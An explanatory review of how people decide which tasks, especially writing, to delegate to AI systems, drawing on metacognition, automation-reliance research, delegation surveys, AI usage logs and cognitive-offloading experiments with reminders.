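# Delegating Writing and Other Tasks to AI: How People Decide What to Hand Over and What to Keep

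## What is delegation to an AI, and what must a person judge?

Delegation to an AI means having an AI system do all or part of a task instead of doing it oneself. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and produce new text, computer code or analysis on request. People delegate letters, summaries, translations and programming to them. For each task, people decide anew whether to delegate, often in a few seconds, based on estimates of their own skill, the AI's skill, the effort each way of working will take, and the quality of the result. Psychologists study such estimates under the name of metacognition, which means judging and directing one's own thinking.

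Suppose an employee has to tell an important client, who has already complained once, that a project will be six weeks late. The employee can write the email alone, write it and ask a language model for comments, or ask the model for a draft and then either revise it or send it unchanged.

People often say "using AI" for all of these routes. Asking for comments is assistance, because the employee still does the writing. Asking for a draft is delegation, because the AI does part of the task that the employee would otherwise have done. Some researchers define delegation more narrowly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf, and contrasts chatbots, which mainly inform and recommend, with agents, which act. The paper cites an analysis by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which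 the share of interactions where users delegated a task to its coding agent rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as also transferring responsibility and accountability. It gives the example of email, where sending a message calls for stricter safeguards than drafting one because a person can't undo it.

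Under these narrower definitions, an employee who asks for a draft and keeps the decision to send it has delegated little. The wider definition suits writing better, since composing the email is most of the work. Composing also involves more discretion than it seems to. "Write to the client about the delay" leaves the employee or the AI to decide whether to apologise, whom to blame and whether to offer a discount.

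Cognitive offloading is a broader notion and much older than AI. The review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) defines it as using physical action to change what a task requires of the mind, so as to reduce the mental demand, such as by programming a phone to give a reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. An employee who jots down the points the email must make is also offloading. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) states that delegating production to an AI "can entail" offloading, but it need not. Someone who spends twenty minutes explaining the client's history to the model and another twenty checking its draft has delegated the writing but may have saved no mental work.

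Reliance, finally, is the extent to which a person's final work follows what the AI supplied. It comes apart from delegation in both directions. The employee may ask for a draft, dislike it and rewrite every sentence, or may write the whole email alone and then accept every comment. Reliance also differs from trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, one that comes in degrees, and they point out that time pressure or effort can separate the two. (Researchers do not all use the word alike. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, mean by reliance the division of planning, execution and checking between person and tool, which is closer to offloading, and the difference matters once anyone tries to put a number on it.)

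### Monitoring, control and confidence

The standard model of metacognition comes from research on memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the basic work, which for the employee means recalling what the client already knows, choosing words and putting sentences in order. The meta level holds a model of how that work is going. Information flows both ways between the levels, which Nelson and Narens compare to a telephone handset. Monitoring, like listening, brings the meta level information about the object level ("this paragraph sounds defensive"). Control, like speaking, changes what happens at the object level by starting, continuing or stopping an action. Control yields no information of its own, so a person who never monitors directs the work without knowing how it is going.

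In these terms, handing the email to an AI is an act of control, because the employee stops one process and starts another in response to what monitoring has shown. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) classifies such decisions the same way.

The monitoring in this model need not be accurate. Nelson and Narens argue that people judge their own minds imperfectly, and that even a distorted self-assessment affects what they do. Their chapter describes a 1988 experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told people to study each item on a list until they were sure they would recall it. People stopped studying because they felt ready, but they recalled only 49% of the items on the test. Likewise, an employee who feels unable to write the email will tend to hand it over, whether or not that feeling is accurate.

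Nelson and Narens had in mind a student preparing for an exam, and their model fits work with AI somewhat less well. When a language model writes the draft, much of the object-level work happens outside the employee's head, where the employee has no hesitation or strain to notice. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024) compare the user to a manager who must set goals, divide up the work and assess what the team produces. They argue that language models demand a lot of both monitoring and control.

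Researchers measure confidence more than any other form of monitoring. Prospective confidence is how sure a person is, before a task, that they will do it well, for example that they can strike the right tone with a client. Retrospective confidence is how sure they are afterwards that they did. Prospective confidence bears on whether to delegate, and retrospective confidence on whether to send the work, revise it or ask for help after all. A study that measures one has not measured the other. Nelson and Narens report that even three common types of judgement about future performance do not correlate highly with each other: how easy something will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows something one cannot currently recall.

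### Calibration and resolution

Confidence can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a writer, Ana, drafts twenty difficult emails and estimates the chance that each will succeed. Twelve succeed, and eight confuse or offend the reader. Ana gives ten drafts an 80% chance and the other ten a 40% chance, so her average estimate is 60%. Her calibration, the match between her average estimate and her actual success rate, is perfect because twelve successes out of twenty is also 60%.

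But six of the ten drafts that she rated at 80% worked, and so did six of the ten that she rated at 40%, so she can't use her confidence to pick out the good drafts. This second property, resolution, is how well a person's confidence separates the cases they get right from those they get wrong. If Ana follows the natural rule of giving the AI whatever she doubts, she does no better than she would by tossing a coin. She hands over ten emails, six of which needed no help, and keeps ten, four of which fail.

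Ben has the opposite trouble. He too drafts twenty emails of which twelve work, but he gives every good draft 90% and every bad one 80%. (The percentages come from an example about general knowledge in Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*.)

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that worked | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 86% |
| Average confidence in drafts that worked | 60% | 90% |
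| Average confidence in drafts that failed | 60% | 80% |

Ben is overconfident by 26 percentage points, but he could find all his failures if he learned to treat "80%" as a warning. For now, he may delegate nothing because he feels fairly sure of everything. Roughly, calibration affects how much a person delegates, while resolution affects whether they delegate the right things.

Fleming and Lau describe the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence in each draft and its outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. The score can be split into three parts, O + C − R. O depends only on the overall success rate *p* and equals *p*(1 − *p*). C is the average squared gap between confidence and the success rate at each level of confidence. R is the average squared gap between the success rate at each level of confidence and the overall success rate,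 so it measures resolution. For Ana the sum is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0 = 0.28. For Ben it is 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. The totals are close, but Ana's fault is a lack of resolution, while Ben's is poor calibration. Ana's C is not zero because it tests calibration at each level of confidence, which is stricter than comparing overall averages. She was 20 points too high on half her drafts and 20 points too low on the rest, and those errors cancel in the overall average.

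Fleming and Lau warn that a single self-rating of ability at a task cannot separate a general tendency to rate oneself high or low from an inability to tell good performance from bad. To separate the two, researchers need people to judge their performance on each case. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction in memory research with a person who expects to get 75% of answers right, and does, but is mistaken about which ones.

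### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In 1997, before people delegated tasks to today's language models, Parasuraman and Riley described three kinds of bad decisions about automation, such as the systems that land aircraft. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance. A firm would be committing abuse if it made its staff put every client email through an AI without considering how this affected their work.

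Lee and See give examples of each failing. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The people in these cases had clear aims, but a person's aims for a piece of writing are often unclear, so the definitions have to mention them. Over-reliance is using or following the AI when the alternative would serve the person's aims better. Under-reliance is not using or following it when doing so would have served those aims better.

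Suppose the AI's draft about the delay is clear and correct, and the employee sends it with one word changed. Whether this was the right choice depends on the employee's goal as well as the draft's quality. If the goal was to finish the email by noon, sending the draft was right, and labouring over the email alone would have been under-reliance. If the employee wanted to learn how to break bad news, sending it was over-reliance, because they missed the practice. If they wanted to write in their own voice to a client of ten years, the draft may be a poor choice even though nothing is wrong with it.

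This is why the older way of scoring reliance, which counts accepting a wrong answer as over-reliance and rejecting a right one as under-reliance, does not carry over well to writing. It works only when answers are simply right or wrong and a right answer is all the person wants. Maier and colleagues argue that the second condition fails for learners, who can be harmed by help that is entirely correct. They draw on research into how students seek help, which distinguishes instrumental requests, where students ask for enough support to continue working on the problem themselves, from executive requests, where they ask for the solution.

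People who want to learn don't necessarily have to use AI sparingly. Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 experienced freelance developers build web applications with AI tools of their choice, then tested how well they understood what they had built. In general, those who offloaded more work understood less. But one cluster offloaded a moderate to high share and still understood their code well, and these developers had been using the tools to learn about unfamiliar parts of the job. The cluster is a small group within a small study, so it is better evidence that heavy use and learning can go together than of how often they do.

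People also have several aims at once. The employee may want to send the email by noon and also to be better at writing such emails next year, and there may be no choice that serves both aims. The definitions also don't specify whose aims should count when an employer wants the work done quickly and the employee wants to learn from doing it.

### The four judgements

Whatever the aim, a person choosing between the routes has four things to judge:

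1. How well can I do this myself?
2. How well can the AI do it?
3. What will each route cost me in time and effort?
4. How good is the result?

To decide whether to delegate a task, a person needs to compare their own ability with the AI's. Someone who writes poorly should still write an email themselves if the AI would do worse, while a good writer may reasonably delegate it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count awareness of one's own capabilities as part of calibrating trust in the person or AI receiving the task.

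Lee and See describe trust in automation with the same two terms as the research on confidence, calibration and resolution. Trust is badly calibrated when it exceeds or falls short of what the automation can do, and it has poor resolution when large differences in capability make only small differences to trust. They add specificity, the degree to which a person trusts particular functions and not just the whole system. A language model may be excellent at tone but have no information about what the employee promised the client by phone last week. A single level of trust in "the AI" will be wrong for one of these, and it will go out of date as the models change.

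The effort of delegating is easy to underestimate because much of it comes after the request. The employee has to explain the situation, read the draft, check it and repair it. Lee and See note that operators may leave automation they trust switched off when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. In the 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents that Mittal and colleagues collected, one user complained of having to supervise an agent so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. This single complaint, which the researchers chose as their opening example, shows only that delegating can take more time than it saves.

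Tomašev and colleagues identify two features of a task that affect how hard it is to judge the result: how easily a person can verify the outcome, and how far success is a matter of preference. When checking an email, the employee can look up the new delivery date, but whether the apology grovels is a question of taste. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of agents departing from what their users expected. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice, though the ratings were opinions and did not test whether users would notice the failures in practice.

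Misjudging the quality of the AI's work also affects later decisions, because the employee makes the other three judgements before the work starts, partly from memories of how earlier attempts turned out. Someone who mistakes a poor draft for a good one sends a bad email and then overestimates the AI on the next task.

The chapter *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) separates three causes of bad choices about using automation: people may fail to notice that they have both an automated and a manual option, they may misjudge what each is worth, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. Better judgement would fix only the second cause. An employee who never thinks to ask the AI for comments hasn't compared the options at all. One who knows that the AI would write a better email, but writes it by hand anyway, has judged the options correctly,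 and may not have chosen badly if doing the writing is part of the aim.

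## Which tasks do people want to hand over, and which do they?

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before AI could write, and at first they did so by ability. The psychologist Paul Fitts addressed the problem in a 1951 report on air traffic control. Researchers in the field that followed, known as function allocation, mostly asked whether a person or a machine does a given job better. By that standard, the employee whose project is late should hand over the email to the client if the AI writes better emails.

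Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 theory of delegation treats delegating as a bet, in which a person weighs each candidate's chance of achieving the goal against the resources and risk involved in using that candidate. An employee may then be right to keep an email to a client even if the AI usually writes better ones, since one tactless sentence could lose the client. Milewski and Lewis suggested that people may not want to delegate when they have little trust or confidence, don't need the automation, or would get nothing useful from it.

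In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) built on this work and asked how much of each task people would like an AI to do, a question that work had mostly not addressed.

### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Lubars and Tan's framework has four factors. Motivation is why a person does the task, difficulty is what the task requires of them, and risk concerns how it may turn out. Trust concerns the AI, including whether the person believes it can do the task and will act in their interest. Lubars and Tan predicted that people would delegate more of what they find difficult and less of what they care about, and that risk would affect how much trust matters.

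They also distinguish four degrees of delegation:

1. The person does the task alone.
2. The person leads and the AI assists, as when the employee writes the email and asks for comments.
3. The AI leads and the person assists, for instance by answering its questions and confirming its draft.
4. The AI does everything, which for the email includes sending it.

To test the framework, Lubars and Tan listed 100 tasks, ranging from brushing one's teeth to deciding on airstrikes and including answering emails at work. They recruited about 1,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person saw one task, rated statements about it on a five-point scale, and chose how much to delegate. Half took a personal survey, in which they imagined doing the task themselves. The other half took an expert survey, in which they imagined asking a qualified person to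 do it, so this survey omitted the questions about motivation.

Few people chose full automation. In both surveys, the most common choice was for the person to lead and the AI to assist. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is full automation, no task averaged 3.5 or more, the level that Lubars and Tan counted as an overall preference for full automation. The averages are weaker evidence than the individual choices, because each survey had only four or five answers per task. With five answers, at least three people must choose full automation for the average to reach 3.5.

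Lubars and Tan then correlated each rating with the degree of delegation that people chose. They ran 25 tests, enough for about one to look significant by chance, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. In the table, parentheses mark correlations that were significant only before the correction, and a dash marks those that were not significant even then.

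| Factor | Component | Personal survey | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Would do the task without needing to | (−0.10) | not asked |
| | Wants to master it | – | not asked |
| | Finds it valuable or important | (−0.13) | not asked |
| Difficulty | Social skills required | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| | Creativity required | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| | Effort required | – | (−0.12) |
| | Expertise required | – | (−0.12) |
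| | Confidence in the person's ability | – | −0.16 |
| Risk | Someone must answer for mistakes | – | (−0.12) |
| | Unpredictable conditions | – | (−0.14) |
| | Harm if it fails | – | (−0.11) |
| Trust | The AI's ability | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Need to understand the AI's reasons | – | – |
| | The AI's alignment with one's values | 0.48 | 0.52 |

In both surveys, people's willingness to hand a task to AI correlates most strongly with how capable they think the AI is. The correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 account for about 27% and 35% of the variance, so most of it remains unexplained. Each person also answered both questions within five minutes, so a general liking for machines could have raised both ratings.

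Contrary to the prediction about difficulty, people wanted to delegate less of a task if it called for social skills or creativity. They also trusted the AI less on such tasks, so their preferences may partly reflect what they thought AI was bad at.

The personal survey found no correlation between people's confidence in their own ability and their preference for AI help. This is the most important result for metacognition, because one would expect people to hand over what they doubt they can do. In the expert survey, there was a weak tendency to prefer more AI help where people had less confidence in the expert. Lubars and Tan suggest that people may want experts to accept help when their ability is in doubt, but be less willing to accept it themselves. The survey's design could also explain the missing correlation. Each person rated only one task, so the survey compares different people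 on different tasks. It can't tell us whether one person would hand over the parts of a week's work they felt unsure about.

In the personal survey, people were less willing to delegate reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8 on the delegation scale) than scheduling an important business meeting with several co-workers (3). They were equally confident of doing either (4.4 out of 5), and both tasks scored 2 for expertise. The meeting carried more risk, which should have made people less willing to delegate it. But the bedtime story scored 4.8 for intrinsic motivation against 2.6 for the meeting, and Lubars and Tan conclude that motivation explains the difference. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because each score averages only five people's ratings and motivation was not statistically significant across all 100 tasks after the correction. People also thought the AI would be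 slightly worse at reading bedtime stories.

Agreement between people was low in both surveys. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.063 for the personal survey and 0.174 for the expert survey. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks. The disagreement may reflect different preferences rather than careless answers, and preferences should differ more about people's own lives than about an expert's work. A task therefore has no single level of delegability that a designer could use for everyone.

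The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to do the tasks they kept or check the AI's work on the ones they handed over. The survey also predates the chatbots that made it common to delegate writing. Respondents were told to think of an AI agent as "a computer, machine, robot, or some other form of automation", and few of them can have used one that drafted a decent letter. If people's opinion of the machine matters as much as the correlations suggest, their answers should have changed as the machines improved, which Lubars and Tan expected.

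### What workers have said since

Later surveys make the choice less abstract by asking workers about tasks from their own jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed American workers between January and May 2025 and found them generally positive about automation, particularly of repetitive and low-value tasks. It also used a five-level scale that runs from full automation to essential human control. Across occupations, the most common pattern was an inverted U, with the middle levels chosen more often than the extremes. This is close to what Lubars and Tan found, although AI had changed a great deal between the two studies.

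*From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that that survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and also discusses a series of workshops with 54 knowledge workers in seven industries. These workers often expected AI to do menial work while a person reviewed it, and they worried about losing skills and about work becoming less human. The paper cautions that such research shows only what workers want AI to do. An employee with strong preferences may still have no say if the firm has already put an agent in charge of client emails.

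Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers about 9,700 Claude users who answered a survey about their work that began in April 2026. One question invited them to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. Over half hoped to work with AI in some form, in careers that still mattered, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. These were regular users, and about 30% of them had computing or mathematical jobs, so they don't represent workers in general. But even these users mostly didn't ask to hand over everything.

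### Handing whole tasks to agents

Frameworks for delegating to agents start with a task that somebody already intends to hand over and address how to do so safely. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that bear on this, including complexity, cost, how much sensitive background the agent needs, and how easily one can verify or undo the result. None of the eleven concerns whether the person enjoys the task or wants to learn it. The framework contains almost nothing about motivation, apart from a remark that a delegator might also consider preserving human skills.

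Trust also plays a different part. Lubars and Tan's respondents had only their impression of the AI to rely on, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want the delegator to decide how to check the work before handing it over. They call this rule contract-first decomposition. If a result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated test of a computer program.

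Splitting a task into parts that can be tested is sensible for software, but it helps less with the email to the client, because no test can settle whether an apology has the right tone. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to give feedback over several rounds. If so, a good deal of writing can't be handed to an agent on the terms they recommend, at least where the writer cares how it reads.

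They also describe a "complexity floor". When a task is short, predictable and unimportant, arranging and checking the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth, so it makes sense to do it directly. Yet workers say minor chores are what they would most like to hand over. Repetition may reconcile the two. A single two-line reply falls below the floor, but two hundred similar replies may not, because the employee has to explain the job only once.

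Checking what the AI produces can become most of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees have started building tools to monitor the agents for them. Few workplaces use AI as heavily as a company that develops it, but in any workplace, "the AI leads and the person assists" means little if the person can't read what the AI has done.

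*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes GAIDeT, a taxonomy for research that classifies what an AI contributes at each stage, from research to publishing, and how much human oversight it receives. It also cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Lubars and Tan's four degrees don't allow for that combination, because on their scale more automation always means less human control. Suppose the employee lets an agent draft and schedule every client email, but can stop any of them before it goes out. The agent does nearly all the work, but the employee keeps the most important decision, which is whether each email gets sent. A survey with a single scale makes people choose between automation and control, which may partly explain why so few choose full automation.

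### What people do when they can choose

In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates sixteen small tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only menus and forms, another could also type requests for an assistant to carry out, and a third had the same assistant and was told to rely on it as much as possible. The assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model that the researchers chose partly for its speed and low cost.

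The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no sign of this. Students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when deleting something and 0.25 when updating something, the reverse of what was expected, though the differences between kinds of operation were not significant. Differences between individual students mattered far more, accounting for about half the variance in use of the assistant. Even among students instructed to rely on it, some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all.

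Dizon and colleagues suspect a stable tendency to trust or distrust machines, but they didn't measure trust. Their result suggests that many people have an automation strategy, a standing approach to whether, when and how to use AI, rather than weighing each task afresh. It's unclear how far this extends beyond the experiment, because the sixteen jobs were much alike and a student who deletes an account in a researcher's test system loses nothing. The type of task might matter more in a set that mixed party invitations with letters of condolence. The researchers also acknowledge that counting messages is a crude measure, because people might handle risk by wording a request more carefully rather than withholding it.

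The assistant saved students effort but not time. Those told to rely on it made 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10 for those who had only the menus, but the two groups took 47 and 48 seconds, a difference well within what chance could produce.

### Students writing essays

An essay is a better test of what people keep, since a student may have reasons to do the writing beyond getting it done. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2025) asked 77 students to spend about half an hour on an essay about automation. The researchers supplied a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, which later models have long surpassed, and neither encouraged nor discouraged its use.

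Of the 77 students, 42 asked ChatGPT at least once for a whole essay or a substantial part of one. Twenty simply asked for the entire essay, mostly pasting in the question and adding little of their own. Fifteen submitted text that came wholly from ChatGPT, while six never used it.

Students with less confidence in their writing sent ChatGPT more messages, but the extra messages were requests to put their ideas into words or to review a draft. How useful students thought ChatGPT was predicted how often they asked for whole essays or large parts of them, while their confidence did not. Similarly, in Lubars and Tan's survey, delegation correlated with people's opinion of the machine but not with their opinion of themselves. The pattern is more credible because two studies with such different methods found it, though neither shows what causes it.

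What students ask ChatGPT for doesn't determine how much they will rely on its answer. One student asked for a complete essay but almost immediately began typing a different one. Seven others asked only for ideas or information and then pasted ChatGPT's words into their essays.

Students in real courses look more restrained. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) studied six writing classes at Boston University where students had ChatGPT Plus, lessons in using it, and permission to let it write up to half of what they submitted. In the chat logs, 18.6% of prompts asked ChatGPT to write something new. Students marked ChatGPT's words in blue, and across 50 papers only 8.2% of the text was blue. *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (Petrova, 2026) adds that more than half the students included no blue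 text.

In Jelson and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, about half of the messages they classified asked for text. Some of the gap arises because Madsen Hardy and colleagues counted requests to finish or extend a draft as revision. Differences in setting would also widen it. The students at Boston University had a grade at stake, a term of instruction, and a teacher who would see the blue words. The students in the experiment were asked to write as if for a grade but didn't receive one, and their reward was a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card. Both groups were writing essays, so a list of tasks that people will or won't delegate would miss much of the difference between them.

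The students' restraint may also be overstated. Only 50 of the 89 students in the classes shared their papers, and Petrova notes that those who had relied heavily on AI might have preferred not to. The measure also depends on students marking their own text honestly and consistently.

The logs show that people delegate partway through a task, which surveys about whole tasks can't capture. Petrova reports that students at Boston University mostly began by asking for help with planning and sources, and that requests for text usually came in the last quarter of a session. Stuff (2026) describes another study, in which several students turned to AI when they felt stuck. "I used a lot of AI because I was struggling," one explained. In Nelson and Narens's terms, students notice a problem through monitoring and respond to it through control. A student could sincerely tell a survey that they like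 to write their own essays and still turn to AI when they get stuck.

### How often people hand over a whole task

The largest body of evidence on what people do hand over comes from Anthropic, which uses an automated system to classify conversations with Claude. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input ("translate this document") or mainly sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It calls a conversation augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, checks their own work with it, or uses it to learn.

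Mittal and colleagues cite a rise to 39% during 2025 in the first of these patterns, requests for a complete task. They cite the figure for a coding agent, but Anthropic's *Economic Index* gives it for its whole sample of Claude conversations, 36% of which involved coding. Automated conversations outnumbered augmented ones for a while, but by November 2025 augmented ones led again, 52% to 45% by Anthropic's count. PPC Land reported that the augmented share reached 53% in February 2026.

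These percentages describe chat, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes that coding has been moving out of chat and into more automated channels. They also count conversations, so a one-line translation has the same weight as a day's collaboration. For both reasons, they don't show that people are delegating less.

The June report compares how people use different products to produce the same kind of work. When users wrote a blog post or article in ordinary chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, the median session had a single human prompt. The difference in how much people leave to Claude shrinks but persists when both products run the same model, so better models explain only part of it. The users may also differ, since someone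 who writes blog posts with a programming tool is probably not a typical blogger, and the logs don't show what happened to the posts afterwards. Still, people delegated different amounts for similar requests, which suggests that a product's design considerably influences how much they decide to hand over.

Experienced users seem to hand over less, at least in chat. In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with Claude and less likely to give it a bare instruction. Anthropic had earlier suggested the opposite. These users may have learned that going back and forth gets better results, or they may have worked this way from the start and stayed, while people who got little from Claude presumably left.

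### Where wishes and behaviour part

Hardly anyone surveyed wants the AI to do everything, yet people in the logs often hand over complete tasks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an automated conversation is not full automation in Lubars and Tan's sense. Someone who asks Claude for a draft and then spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere has led the work throughout, but Anthropic's classifier would process only the request.

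What people want to hand over and what they do hand over differ more sharply when tasks are compared by kind. Workers say that they want to be rid of repetitive, low-value work, and Lubars and Tan's respondents wanted to keep tasks that called for creativity. Yet Anthropic's ratings of how much Claude decides for itself were high for websites, games and presentations, and low for calculations and translations. People leave the most to the AI in work that involves many choices, partly because tasks such as translation leave less to decide. Users also stay involved in demanding work. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude produced more per turn, and users took about one and a half times as many turns.

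Neither people's stated preferences nor their behavior showed a clear link to risk. Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation between risk and preferences after correcting for the number of tests, and risk made no detectable difference to what the students in Dizon and colleagues' study did. Neither study is strong enough to show that people ignore risk, but both give little support for designing an agent on the assumption that users will hold back when the stakes are high.

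Measuring how far people depart from their own wishes requires data on what the same people want to hand over and what they do hand over. Anthropic's survey comes closest, because it links respondents' answers to their sessions. Respondents who automated more of their conversations also thought that AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over whole tasks may learn what the AI can do, or that people who already believe in it may be more willing to hand them over. If the first explanation is right, people who never delegate have little chance to correct a low opinion of the AI.

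## How do people choose between their own effort and an outside aid?

Surveys and chat logs can show what people hand over, but not whether they were right to, because nobody knows how well they would have done alone. Psychologists who study reminders can find this out by having people do the same memory task with and without an aid, then letting them choose between the two. The tasks are nothing like writing an email, but they let researchers measure how far a person's choice fell short of the best one.

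### Acting on a belief about oneself

The 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading*, by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, proposed a metacognitive model in which people judge how well they would do a task unaided and turn to an aid when they expect to do badly. In a summary reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, Risko and Gilbert add that these judgements may be wrong, so people may use aids they don't need or go without aids they do need.

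Alternatively, people might use notes because experience or instruction has taught them that notes help in certain situations, without judging their own memory at all. To distinguish this explanation from the model, researchers need cases where people's beliefs about their memory don't match their actual ability.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer task that Gilbert built to study this choice. People drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except that they are told beforehand to do something different with a particular circle, such as dragging number 3 to the top. They can keep this instruction in mind, or move the 3 close to the top edge straight away so that its position reminds them when its turn comes.

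In one study, people first did a task without reminders and estimated how well they were doing, then did it again with reminders allowed. Those who had remembered less set more reminders, and so did those who were less confident, regardless of how much they had remembered. In one of the experiments, confidence was unrelated to accuracy (correlation −0.01) but still predicted who set reminders. This is hard to explain if people were responding only to how often their memory had failed them.

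The researchers had told these people how to set a reminder, which rarely happens in everyday life. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, let about half of their 363 participants discover the method themselves. This group set fewer reminders, but again the less confident set more. Ava Scott and Gilbert found something similar outside the laboratory, according to the abstracts of the University of Geneva's *2nd Cognitive Offloading Meeting* (2024). They asked 112 people to list their plans for the next three days. People had set reminders for the plans they felt less sure of remembering, and also for the more important ones.

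People who expect to forget something do not always set a reminder. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which children under nine knew that they would forget more with three instructions than with one, yet were no more likely to set reminders for the harder version. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the children monitored their memory correctly but did not use what they knew to control their behavior.

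### Putting a price on reminders

People who act on their doubts may still be choosing well. Reminders take time and effort to set, and nobody sets one for brushing their teeth, so what matters is whether people use them when the benefit exceeds the cost. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, made the cost explicit by having people give up points for reminders. In later versions, the task usually goes like this:

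1. The participant drags 25 numbered circles out of a box in order. Ten of them first appear in a colour, which fades after two seconds, and the participant must drag each of these to the side of the box with that colour when its turn comes.
2. In some rounds the participant has to rely on memory. In others they have to set reminders, by moving each coloured circle towards its side at once. These rounds show how accurate the participant is each way.
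3. In nine more rounds the participant chooses. A correct circle earns 10 points from memory but only 1 to 9 points with reminders, and the offer changes each time.
4. The researchers estimate the offer at which the participant switches to reminders, and compare it with the offer at which switching starts to pay.

Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, give the formulas:

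Optimal switching point = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

Reminder bias = optimal switching point − actual switching point

The actual switching point is the offer at which the participant is equally likely to choose either method. Researchers estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the nine choices.

Take someone who gets 60% of the coloured circles right from memory and 100% with reminders. Their optimal switching point is 10 × 0.6 ÷ 1, or 6 points. Below that they should trust their memory, and above it they should take the reminders. If they in fact switch at 4, their reminder bias is +2. When the offer is 5 points they will take it and earn 50 points on the ten circles, although memory would have earned them 60 on average. If they hold out until 8, their bias is −2, and at an offer of 7 they will earn about 60 points when they could have had 70. (If reminders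 got them only 96% right, the optimal switching point would rise to 6.25, since a slightly unreliable aid has to pay slightly more.)

Heavy use of reminders is not necessarily overuse, because the researchers work out the optimum for each person. Gilbert and colleagues' review includes a study in which older adults set more reminders than younger adults but were less biased towards using them. The older adults had worse memory for the task, so they needed the help.

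Most groups tested this way have used too many reminders. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, tested 600 people, who averaged 59.2% from memory and 96.1% with reminders. Their average bias toward reminders was small (+0.52 points), and the standard deviation was about 2.5 points, so a good many people must have used too few. People's choices were also related to how much reminders helped them, as those who benefited most tended to switch to reminders at lower offers (a correlation of 0.36).

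### Why people set too many reminders

People overuse reminders partly because they underrate their memory. Boldt and colleagues' participants expected to remember 3.6 percentage points less than they did, and the more a person underrated their memory, the more they overused reminders. The correlation between confidence and overuse was only −0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overuse between people.

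Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Gilbert and colleagues changed people's confidence. They varied whether the practice rounds were easy or hard and whether the feedback, which was always accurate, was worded encouragingly ("Well done") or discouragingly. People whose confidence rose used fewer reminders afterwards, even though their memory was no better.

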